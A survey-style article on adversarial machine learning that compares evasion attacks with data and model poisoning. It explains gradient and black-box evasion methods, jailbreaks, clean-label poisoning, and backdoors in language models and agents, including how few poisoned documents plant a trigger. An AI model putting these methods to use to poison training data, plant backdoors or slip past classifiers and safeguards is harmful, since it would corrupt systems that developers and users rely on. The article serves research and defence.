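# Data and model poisoning compared with adversarial examples: mechanisms, risk taxonomies and defences

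## Training, use, and the points where an attacker can act

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. An attacker can make such a system fail by corrupting its training data (data poisoning), tampering with the model itself (model poisoning), or crafting an input that a sound model gets wrong, without changing the data or the model (an adversarial example). *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the subject back to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a filter and leave it readable. The filters' rules came from statistics over example emails, and the attack exploited differences between those statistics and what a person would call spam, not a bug in the usual sense.

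### How a model learns

A model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. In a neural network, the design behind most current AI systems, the parameters are mainly weights, which are the strengths of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers.

Training sets a model's parameters from data. The developer chooses a loss, a formula that summarises the model's errors on the training examples as one number, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce it, usually in many small steps. In Biggio and Roli's notation, the training data are a set D of n examples, each an input x with its label y, and training looks for the parameters w that minimise an objective ℒ(D, w). The objective is typically the loss plus a regularisation term, which penalises extreme parameter values. Because the objective depends on D, a person who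 can change D can change w without altering the model directly.

A toy classifier sorts points on a line into two classes, A and B. Its training data are 100 labelled points from each class, with a mean of 0 for A and 10 for B. The model has two parameters, one number for each class, and the loss is the sum of the squared distances between each training point and the number for its class. The mean of each class minimises this loss, so training sets the parameters to 0 for A and 10 for B. A new point goes to the class with the nearer mean, so the boundary lies halfway between them, at (0 + 10) / 2 = 5. A point at 6 that belongs to class B is 4 away from B's mean and 6 away from A's, so the classifier labels it correctly.

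That last step, using the trained model on a new input, is called inference. The parameters stay fixed at 0 and 10 no matter how many points come in.

Developers train large models in stages. They first pre-train a base model on a huge and varied collection of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts. They then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as a collection of X-ray images. Many developers continue fine-tuning after release to keep a system up to date. "Training time" covers pre-training, fine-tuning and later retraining, while "inference time" is the period in which people use a trained model on new inputs. If a developer keeps updating a system, the two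 alternate for as long as it stays in service.

### Where an attacker can act

An email provider might build a spam filter on top of a language model trained on text that another company scraped from the web. There is too much of this text for anyone to read. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to make the best use of its computing power. Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text. An attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on the list and put new content on the pages before the next developer downloads them.

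The provider then fine-tunes the language model on emails that its users have marked as spam or legitimate, and repeats this as new reports arrive. Anyone with an account can contribute to that data. Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the resulting model benefits the attacker. People who can do this include website owners, paid annotators, people who rate a system's answers, and ordinary users of any system that learns from its traffic.

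Such attacks have happened. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours because users had poisoned it through the conversations it was learning from. At about the same time, as Vassilev and colleagues recount, attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift what Google's Gmail filter treated as spam. Someone also submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that collects and classifies suspicious files, and the service began to misclassify that family. All of these attackers used a channel that the operator had opened to the public and relied on the operator to keep retraining.

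Vassilev and colleagues say poisoning is difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over the training process. In the same document, they warn that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training. Both statements can be true, because the difficulty depends almost entirely on where a developer gets data. A hospital that trains a model on its own scans gives outsiders far less opportunity to poison its data than a company that scrapes the web.

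An attacker can also act through the language model under the spam filter. The provider's engineers downloaded it from a third party and have only that party's account of what went into it. Model poisoning means directly altering a model's parameters, updates, structure or training code. A supplier of pre-trained models can do this, as can a cloud company that trains a model for a customer, the maintainer of an open-source library that the training code calls, or an employee with write access to the stored weights. In federated learning, many phones or institutions each train on their own data and send parameter changes, called updates, to a central server, which combines them. Any participant can send a malicious update. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) states that an attacker who can alter the learning algorithm controls the model and is hard to defend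 against.

Once the filter is running, its inputs come from everyone who sends email. An adversarial example is an input crafted to make a trained model give a wrong output, and an attack that uses such inputs is called evasion. Here, an adversarial example would be a spam message that the sender has reworded until the filter lets it through. This kind of access is the easiest to get, because a service usually has to accept inputs from outsiders to be useful to them. An attacker may not even need an account. Someone attacking a camera that reads road signs only needs to be able to put a sticker on a sign.

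### Threat models

Whether the spam filter is secure depends on the attacker it faces. A threat model describes that attacker's goal (what they want), capability (what they can change) and knowledge (what they know). Biggio and Roli use these three parts in their threat model. Later work, including *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) and the poisoning survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), applies them to attacks during both training and use.

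An availability attack aims to make a system useless or unreliable for everyone. Early researchers did this to spam filters by training them on spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filters then began to block legitimate mail, and people switch off a filter that does this often enough. An integrity attack aims to make a system give outputs the attacker wants, such as letting one spammer's messages through, while it works normally for everybody else. Vassilev and colleagues note that availability poisoning usually shows up in routine measures of accuracy because it lowers accuracy overall. An integrity attack on a handful of inputs can leave those measures almost unchanged.

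An attacker can target integrity or availability during either training or use, though this took time to become clear. Biggio and Roli classified attacks by goal and by the data the attacker controls. Their grid listed poisoning under both integrity and availability but evasion only under integrity, and its cell for availability attacks through test inputs was empty. Energy-latency attacks, which Vassilev and colleagues describe, belong in that cell. These attacks send a trained model inputs that make it use far more time and electricity than usual. Both works also cover privacy attacks, which extract information about a model or its training data. Those are a separate subject because they can succeed without the system giving a wrong answer.

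An attacker's goal can be more or less specific. The attacker may want one particular input misclassified or any input at all, and may need a specific wrong answer or accept any wrong answer. For example, a burglar trying to pass a face-recognition lock needs to be identified as one of the residents, while a fugitive trying to avoid a camera network only needs to be identified as somebody else.

In a threat model, the attacker's capability is what they can alter and by how much. At training time, they might control one per cent of the examples, with or without control over the labels. For instance, someone who uploads files to a malware-scanning service chooses the files, but antivirus engines supply the labels. At inference time, the usual limit is a perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that the threat model allows. The task often adds other limits, since altered malware must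 still run and altered spam must still promote its product.

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) distinguishes between being able to read something and being able to change it, since an attacker may have only one of these abilities. For example, one attacker may have a copy of every training email but be unable to alter any of them, while another may be able to add emails to the training set without knowing what else it contains.

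**Knowledge.** With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the form in which inputs reach the model, the learning algorithm and the parameters. With black-box access, the attacker can submit inputs and see the outputs, but knows little or nothing else. Grey-box access covers cases in between, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights. What an attacker knows depends largely on how the developer releases the model. Publishing the weights gives everyone most of what a white-box attacker needs, while offering the model only through an online interface limits outsiders to sending queries.

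Researchers assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows everything about the target, although few real attackers do. This lets them study the worst case. It also avoids relying on secrecy, since a defence that works only while its design is secret may stop working once somebody discovers it. Vassilev and colleagues therefore assume that a white-box attacker also knows the defences. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack.

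Black-box access gives an attacker less to work with than white-box access, but more than the name suggests. Biggio and Roli dispute the claim that some attacks need no knowledge at all. Someone attacking a network that tells animals apart, for example, knows that it was trained on pictures of animals and takes pixels as input. They also point out that an attack can fail without such basic knowledge. For example, inserting code that never runs has no effect on a malware detector that judges programs by what they do when they run. An attacker who does know the task can gather similar data, train a substitute model, use full knowledge of the substitute to develop an attack, and try it on the real target, where it often works too. Attackers can also query the target directly. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier.

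Many attackers make adversarial examples without optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues summarise a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had only cropped, masked or blurred images.

In poisoning, the attacker's knowledge can also include the inputs that the model will later face, which *Wild Patterns Reloaded* lists separately. A poisoner who wants one particular email to get through has to act weeks or months before it arrives, and some attacks work as intended only if the attacker already has that email.

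Biggio and Roli combine the three parts in a single expression. Let Φ be the set of manipulated datasets D′ that the attacker's capability permits, θ what the attacker knows, and 𝒜(D′, θ) a score for how well D′ serves the attacker's goal. The best attack is the D′ in Φ that makes 𝒜(D′, θ) largest. The expression describes evasion when D′ consists of inputs to a finished model, and poisoning when D′ consists of training examples. Poisoning is the harder problem to solve because each candidate D′ leads to a different trained model, and the attacker has to work out what that model would do.

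### The same error by two routes

The toy classifier is small enough to work through both attacks by hand. Suppose the attacker wants an integrity violation in which the classifier labels the point at 6 as A, although it belongs to class B.

An inference-time attacker cannot change the classifier, so the boundary stays at 5 and the attacker has to move the point. Any shift of more than 1 to the left is enough, so the attack succeeds with a perturbation budget of 2 but fails with a budget of 0.5. A white-box attacker can compute the boundary from the two means. A black-box attacker can find it by submitting 0, which the classifier labels A, and 6, which it labels B, then repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining gap. After eight queries in all, the gap runs from about 4.97 to 5.06, and the classifier already labels 4.97 as A. The moved point still belongs to class B, just as reworded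 spam is still spam.

A training-time attacker leaves the point at 6 and moves the boundary past it. The boundary is half the sum of the two means, so that sum has to rise from 10 to more than 12. If B's mean stays at 10, A's mean has to rise from 0 to above 2. The attacker can raise it by adding or altering training points, or by overwriting the stored mean. The classifier then labels the unaltered point at 6 as A. It gives the same label to any other point between 5 and the new boundary, whoever submits it.

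## Adversarial examples: changing the input of a finished model

The toy classifier has a single feature, so an attacker can evade it by moving the input to the left. An image or an email has thousands of features, and the attacker has to decide which to change, in which direction and by how much. Most research methods treat this as an optimisation problem, much like the one a developer solves to train the model.

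### The attack as an optimisation

Whereas training adjusts the parameters to make the loss small, an attacker making an adversarial example holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to make the loss large. Let x be the original input, y its correct label, w the trained parameters, d the perturbation and e the perturbation budget. The attacker's problem, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, is:

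maximise L(w, x + d, y) over d, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ e

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the perturbation, which researchers measure in several ways. Under the maximum norm, it is the largest change to any one feature, so a budget of 0.06 lets the attacker change every feature by up to 0.06. Under the Euclidean norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a big change to one feature leaves less of the budget for the others.

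An attacker who wants a particular wrong label can minimise the loss for that label instead. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest perturbation that produced it.

The budget is a substitute for requiring that x + d still deserve the label y, which is harder to write down. For photographs, a small enough change to each pixel is invisible, so the label still applies. In other tasks, such as text classification, a numerical limit can be a poor substitute because changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

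### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It assigns one class if the total, or score, is above zero, and the other class otherwise. Suppose a classifier uses 1,000 features, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and some input has a score of +0.5. The attacker can raise or lower each feature by at most 0.06.

The attacker changes every feature by 0.06, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.06 = 0.0006, but all 1,000 together lower it by 0.6, from +0.5 to −0.1, so the classifier assigns the other class. An attacker who could change only one feature would have to move it by more than 50 to get the same result.

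Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each feature goes up or down by 0.06, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.0006 × √1,000, or 0.019. That is roughly a thirtieth of the change the attacker achieves by following the signs of the weights.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the general rule that changing each of n features by e can move the score by e × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. Inputs with many features are so exposed because the possible change in the score grows with n, even if the change to each feature stays the same size. In earlier experiments on handwritten digits, Szegedy's group found that random noise that made the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while crafted perturbations about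 a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

### Two gradient methods

In a neural network, a feature's effect on the output depends on the values of the other features, so the attacker cannot rely on the signs of the weights. The attacker instead uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each feature, the rate at which the loss rises as that feature increases. Backpropagation, which developers use during training to compute gradients for the parameters, can also compute this gradient.

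The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, uses the gradient once. The attacker runs the original input through the model, computes the loss for the correct label and then the gradient, and throws away everything about the gradient except its signs. Every feature with a positive sign goes up by e and every feature with a negative sign goes down by e:

d = e × sign(∇ₓ L(w, x, y))

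For a linear classifier with two classes, the fast gradient sign method gives the most damaging perturbation that the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. With a budget of 0.25, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99 per cent. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. People can see a change of 0.25, though they can still read the digit. On a colour photograph, a budget of 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time.

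These results persuaded Goodfellow and his co-authors that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too much like linear models. Many networks divide the space of inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one, so if this explanation is right, an input and its adversarial version should usually share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found them in different regions, with more region boundaries along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The arithmetic of many small changes is still correct, but it does not fully explain what happens in a deep network. Another explanation is that models rely on patterns in the data that people do not perceive.

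Bends also limit the fast method itself. The gradient describes the loss close to x, and after a full step of size e it may point somewhere else. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every feature by a small amount a in the direction of its sign.
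3. If any feature is now more than e from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat until the loss stops rising, then start again from another random point and keep the best result.

For example, a pixel with an original value of 0.50, a budget of 0.06 and steps of 0.02 has to stay between 0.44 and 0.56. If it starts at 0.55 and the gradient is positive, it moves to 0.57 and the projection returns it to 0.56. If the gradient's sign has changed by the next step because the other pixels have also moved, the pixel goes down to 0.54. The fast method can't make that correction because it takes only one step.

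A search like this could easily get stuck at a poor answer, so Mądry and colleagues tested it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their experiments covered two sets of small images, and they acknowledge that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist. An adversarial example may therefore exist even if the search doesn't find one.

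### From spam filters to image classifiers

The spam-filter attacks of 2004 worked on linear classifiers, where an attacker who knows the weights can see which words to add or remove. In 2013, two groups independently used gradients to extend the idea to other models.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013; public copy 2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. They argued that an attacker should go well past the classifier's decision boundary, because the defender could undo a narrower evasion by adjusting the threshold slightly. They also noticed that following the gradient can lead to inputs unlike anything in the training data, where little constrains the classifier's score and the search may stall. They therefore added a term to the objective that rewards resemblance to known legitimate files. The attacker may then have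 to make more changes, but the search is less likely to fail.

An attacker can add content to a PDF file but cannot easily remove any without breaking the file. Even so, according to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to get past a linear detector.

The other group, Szegedy and colleagues, was studying how neural networks represent images and coined the term "adversarial example". They could make AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label a range of unrelated photographs as ostriches, with changes averaging 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. This kind of attack worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied. The result attracted so much attention because the same networks did very well on ordinary test images, so good test accuracy was evidently a poor guide to how a network would perform on deliberately chosen inputs.

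### Attacks without access to the parameters

An attacker who lacks the parameters cannot compute the gradient but may be able to estimate it. If a service returns a confidence score with each answer, the attacker can raise one feature slightly, submit the input again and note how the score changes. Recovering all the weights of the linear classifier with 1,000 features takes 1,001 queries, one for the original input and one for each feature. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 150,000 values, so practical methods save queries by changing many features at once.

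The Boundary Attack, which Vassilev and colleagues describe, works against services that return only a label. The attacker starts from an input that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original input in random steps, discarding any step after which the model gives the right answer. The result is an input close to the original that the model still gets wrong.

Researchers usually measure the effort behind such attacks in queries, which can be misleading. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, analysed a 2021 contest in which entrants had to alter ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked, so that seven detectors would pass them. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The winners, a team of two, used 320 queries and submitted their last entry on day 42. The third-placed entrant, who worked alone, used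 608 queries but finished on day 12. The fourth team made 9,982 queries, apparently by automating the work.

A live service may not allow that many attempts. Apruzzese and colleagues explain that Facebook checks for automated activity and fake accounts before its content classifiers make the final decision. A spammer whose post disappears usually cannot tell which layer caught it, so the removal reveals little about the classifier.

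An attacker can avoid most of these queries through transfer, which means developing the attack on a substitute model and then using it on the target. Biggio and colleagues recommend training the substitute on labels obtained from the target where possible, because the substitute should copy the target's decisions, including its mistakes.

Adversarial examples transfer because separately trained models often make the same errors. Szegedy's group made adversarial examples for each of six digit classifiers and tried them on the other five. Between 2 and 87.1 per cent caused errors, depending on the pair of models. The highest figure was between two linear classifiers, and random noise of the same size caused an error rate of only 5 per cent on the same target. The lowest figures came from pairs of models with different designs. All the examples used the smallest change that worked on the original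 model, which may have made them less likely to work on another. Some also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data, so memorising the same images cannot be the only cause.

Vassilev and colleagues, citing *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, say that the target model's inherent vulnerability and the substitute model's complexity both influence whether a transferred attack succeeds. They also describe universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors when added to most images and work across several network designs. An attacker can compute such a pattern once and reuse it.

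### What attackers do in practice

All these methods come from researchers. Apruzzese and colleagues carried out their phishing-detector study to find out whether criminals use them. The detector uses several image classifiers to check screenshots for logos, login forms and other signs of imitation. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages imitating or belonging to the 40 most targeted domains, and marked 9,174 as too uncertain to decide automatically. The researchers inspected about half of these by eye and found 100 possible adversarial examples among 4,600 pages.

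The attackers' most common trick was to restyle the company's name, which they did on 25 of the 100 pages. Blurred logos appeared on 23 pages, cropping on 20 and masking on 3. Some pages left out the logo or the name. Nothing suggested that anyone had computed a gradient, although the researchers concede that only the attackers could confirm this.

The 100 pages in 4,600 do not measure how often attackers evade the detector, because the researchers chose to stop at 100 and looked only at pages the detector had marked as uncertain. This excluded pages that the detector confidently passed as legitimate, where an optimised attack would have worked best. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent.

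Attackers also have an economic reason to use simple tricks. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that the optimisation in an adversarial-example attack takes few resources compared with building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on them. He also saw little reason to prioritise adversarial examples while so many attacks of more common kinds were already getting past detection.

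Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger collection. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, they tested detectors on about 451,000 real phishing sites reported between 2021 and 2023 and inspected 6,000 failures by hand. Attackers had removed logos, changed their colours or taken the login form off the page. The team also perturbed logos using full access to a model, and these logos defeated logo-based detectors and transferred between them. So although criminals seem uninterested in gradient methods, the detectors would not necessarily withstand them.

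Attackers can fool face recognition without any optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, an identity-checking service used by US state agencies, recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020 with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. In a later case, prosecutors said a man used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

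### Language models and direct prompting attacks

Gradient methods suit text less well than images, because a pixel can become slightly brighter but a word such as "invoice" cannot change by a tiny amount. An attacker has to substitute, insert or delete whole pieces of text, and can use gradients only to choose which changes to try. If the target is a classifier, such as a spam filter, the altered text also has to keep its meaning.

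That last condition falls away when the attacker is the user of a chatbot. In a direct prompting attack, the user writes a prompt intended to make a language model produce output that its developer has tried to prevent. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack that gets around a model's refusal to answer a certain kind of request. The parameters stay fixed, as in any evasion attack, but there is no original input x that the prompt has to resemble. The attacker can use a role-play scenario, another language or a page of apparent nonsense, because no third person has to find the prompt normal. (In indirect prompt injection, the attacker instead puts instructions in a document or web page that somebody else's system will read.)

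The optimisation therefore no longer has the constraint ‖d‖ ≤ e, and the attacker can search through any text that the model accepts. The developer's rules about acceptable output also replace the correct label y. These rules are less exact than a label, so researchers have to judge whether each answer breaks them before they can calculate an attack success rate.

Vassilev and colleagues describe a chatbot that refuses a request containing a forbidden word but answers when the user draws the word with keyboard characters. The two prompts mean the same thing, so the model should treat them alike. But they differ by many characters, so a defence that covered only small edits to the first prompt would miss the second. The example shows that a refusal can depend on the form of a request, but not how many current chatbots would fail in the same way.

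Models that accept images as well as text again let an attacker apply gradient methods directly to continuous pixel values. In the research that Vassilev and colleagues reviewed in 2025, some papers found that combining images and text gave a model some protection, while others reported successful attacks on both together.

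## Data poisoning: changing what a model learns from

A poisoner has to choose the data before training and predict how it will affect the model, whereas other attackers can test inputs on a finished model. Much of the research on poisoning is about making that prediction or carrying out attacks that don't need it.

### A problem inside a problem

Let D be the clean training data, P the poison, and ℒ the objective that training minimises. S(w) is a score for how well a model with parameters w serves the attacker. The attacker's problem is:

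maximise S(w′) over P,

where w′ is the w that minimises ℒ(D ∪ P, w)

The second line represents the developer's ordinary training run on clean and poisoned data together. Researchers call this a bilevel problem because one optimisation is nested inside another. The threat model restricts P, for instance by capping the number of poisoned examples or by having someone other than the attacker assign the labels.

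Evasion involves only one level of optimisation. Each gradient step requires one forward and one backward pass through a trained model, so a 100-step attack on an image classifier takes seconds. In principle, a poisoner who wants to compare 100 versions of P has to train 100 models.

There is a shortcut if the loss is smooth and has a single lowest point. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, show that when poison makes up a small share ε of the training data, the parameters move by about:

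−ε H⁻¹ g

g is the gradient of the loss on the poison minus the gradient on the clean data, both taken at the parameters that clean training would produce. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. The inverse of H is large in directions where the clean loss is almost flat, so poison has the most influence over behaviour that the clean data barely constrain.

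For a neural network with a billion parameters, H has a billion rows and a billion columns. Training also stops before reaching any lowest point, and the result depends on the random starting values and the order of the examples. An outside attacker usually doesn't have D. Practical attacks therefore replace the inner problem with one that takes less computation, or use poison simple enough that the attacker can guess its effect.

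### Seven points

For the toy classifier, the inner problem can be solved with one line of arithmetic. To get the point at 6 labelled A, the attacker must raise A's mean from 0 to above 2.

Suppose the attacker adds seven points at 33, all labelled A. The mean of class A becomes (100 × 0 + 7 × 33) / 107, or 2.16, and the boundary moves from 5 to (2.16 + 10) / 2, or 6.08. The classifier now labels the untouched point at 6 as A. Adding only six points at 33 would not have been enough, because the boundary would have moved only to 5.93.

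The attacker can use more points to make each one look less strange. One point at 203 would be enough, but anyone who plotted the data would notice it. If the points are placed at 10, in the middle of class B, the attack takes 26 of them, but each looks like an ordinary labelling mistake.

More clean data makes this attack harder. With 10,000 clean points in each class, the attacker needs 646 poisoned points at 33, because the poison has to outweigh a hundred times as many clean points. The share of poison needed stays about the same. Until recently, researchers generally assumed that poisoning a language model also required a roughly constant share of the training data.

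### Availability and targeted poisoning

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter that scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. In their availability attack, the attacker sends the victim emails containing a whole dictionary. The victim correctly marks them as spam, and the filter learns that ordinary words are signs of spam.

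A few such emails do so much damage because they mostly affect the scores of rare words, and a language has many rare words. Suppose a filter has learned from 1,000 legitimate emails and 1,000 spam emails, and "plumber" appears in 20 of the legitimate emails and 5 of the spam emails. The word's score is its frequency in spam divided by the sum of its frequencies in spam and legitimate mail: 0.5 / (0.5 + 2) = 0.2. A score below 0.5 counts as a sign of legitimate mail. The attacker then sends 20 dictionary emails, about 1 per cent of the new total. "Plumber" now appears in 25 of 1,020 spam emails, and its score rises to 0.55. A common word that started with the same score, from 400 legitimate emails and 100 spam emails, rises only to 0.23.

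In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants a wrong answer on particular inputs and normal behaviour elsewhere. Nelson and colleagues did this to the same filter by filling the spam only with words they expected in one future message, such as a rival company's bid for a contract. The filter blocks the bid when it arrives. The attacker must guess the wording in advance, but the attack disrupts the victim's other mail much less than the dictionary attack does.

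### Clean-label poisoning

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls some training examples but not their labels. The term describes only this limit on the attacker, so a clean-label attack can also be targeted or install a backdoor. The dictionary emails were correctly labelled as spam, but they would look odd to anyone who opened them. Work on images has tried to make poison that is correctly labelled and also passes inspection.

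Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs!*, did this with a method called feature collision. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label one particular photograph of a fish as a dog. The classifier consists of a large network that turns each image into a list of features, and a small final layer that sorts those features into classes. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog and makes slight changes to its pixels until the network gives it nearly the same features as the fish:

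minimise ‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖² over p

Here t is the fish, b is the original dog, p is the poisoned picture and f(·) gives the features. The first term pulls p towards the fish in feature space. The second keeps it looking like the dog, and β sets the balance between them. An honest annotator labels p as a dog. When the developer retrains the final layer, that layer has to put p on the dog side of the boundary. The fish ends up on that side too because it has almost the same features.

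The attacker never simulates the training run. The attack works well if the developer reuses a public network and trains only the final layer, because the features stay fixed. If the developer trains the whole network, it can learn new features that separate p from the fish again, so the attack needs more poisoned examples.

Gradient alignment, which Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Witches' Brew*, works better under full training. Training on the fish with the label "dog" would push the parameters in a certain direction. The attacker can't insert that example, because an annotator would correct the label. Instead, the attacker perturbs a batch of correctly labelled images until their gradient points in nearly the same direction. Each training step on those images then has roughly the same effect as a step on the mislabelled fish.

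### Backdoors

In targeted poisoning, the attacker must choose the target inputs beforehand, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses a trigger and can later add it to any input.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard demonstration of a backdoor in *BadNets*. They took photographs of stop signs, added a small sticker to each, changed the label to "speed limit", and trained a road-sign detector on these pictures along with the normal ones. The detector classified stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. It did about as well as a clean detector on ordinary test images, so measuring its accuracy on them would not have revealed the backdoor. Some of the effect remained after the researchers retrained the network on another country's signs. In their scenario the attacker ran the training process for a customer, but the method needs only control of some images and labels.

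A linear classifier shows why clean data offer so little protection. Suppose one feature is 1 when the sticker is present and 0 when it is absent. During training, each example changes a feature's weight in proportion to the feature's value. That value is 0 in every clean example, so the poisoned examples alone determine the sticker's weight, however many clean examples are added. In the seven-point attack, by contrast, every clean A point pulled the mean back towards 0. A deep network shares its weights among many features, so clean examples have some effect on the backdoor, but the linear case makes it plausible that a backdoor could need a fixed number of poisoned examples rather than a fixed share of the training data.

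### How many documents a language model needs

Earlier experiments on language models set the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, typically 0.1 per cent, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage matters. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

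They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of data. Each of these eight set-ups had versions with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and they repeated every version with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

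The backdoor was a denial-of-service attack, meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a value of 50 corresponds roughly to guessing among 50 equally likely tokens.

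With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, and the increases exceeded 200 by the end of training. It failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but their backdoors were not visibly weaker.

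The team then resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to test another behaviour, switching from English to German. They varied the share of poison between 0.1 and 5 per cent, and success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more examples when they were concentrated in fewer training steps. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour, though they did not test this directly.

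The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface to switch language. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the attack success rate above 80 per cent, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. However, the number needed fell from 90 to 20 when the learning rate was 16 times higher, because each example then changes the parameters more.

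Further training on clean data weakened these backdoors, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. In the German-language experiments, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly during continued pre-training. When all of Llama's poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 later clean examples brought the success rate close to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut it to below 30 per cent. Those examples directly countered the hidden behaviour, and a developer who did not know about the backdoor would have no particular reason to use them.

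The experiment is limited because no model had more than 13 billion parameters and producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same objection and adds that the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also measured the backdoor right after pre-training, so they could not tell whether it would survive the later stages that turn a base model into a product.

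### Harder behaviours and later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up both questions that Souly's team had left open. They tested whether poisoned pre-training data could make an agent (a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer) run a command chosen by the attacker. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They then used only clean data for the later stages of fine-tuning on worked examples, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

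They tested two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request without further action by the attacker. The table gives the attack success rate after the last stage of training, with 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned. "Any of 32" counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

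| Parameters | File path, any of 32 | File path, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
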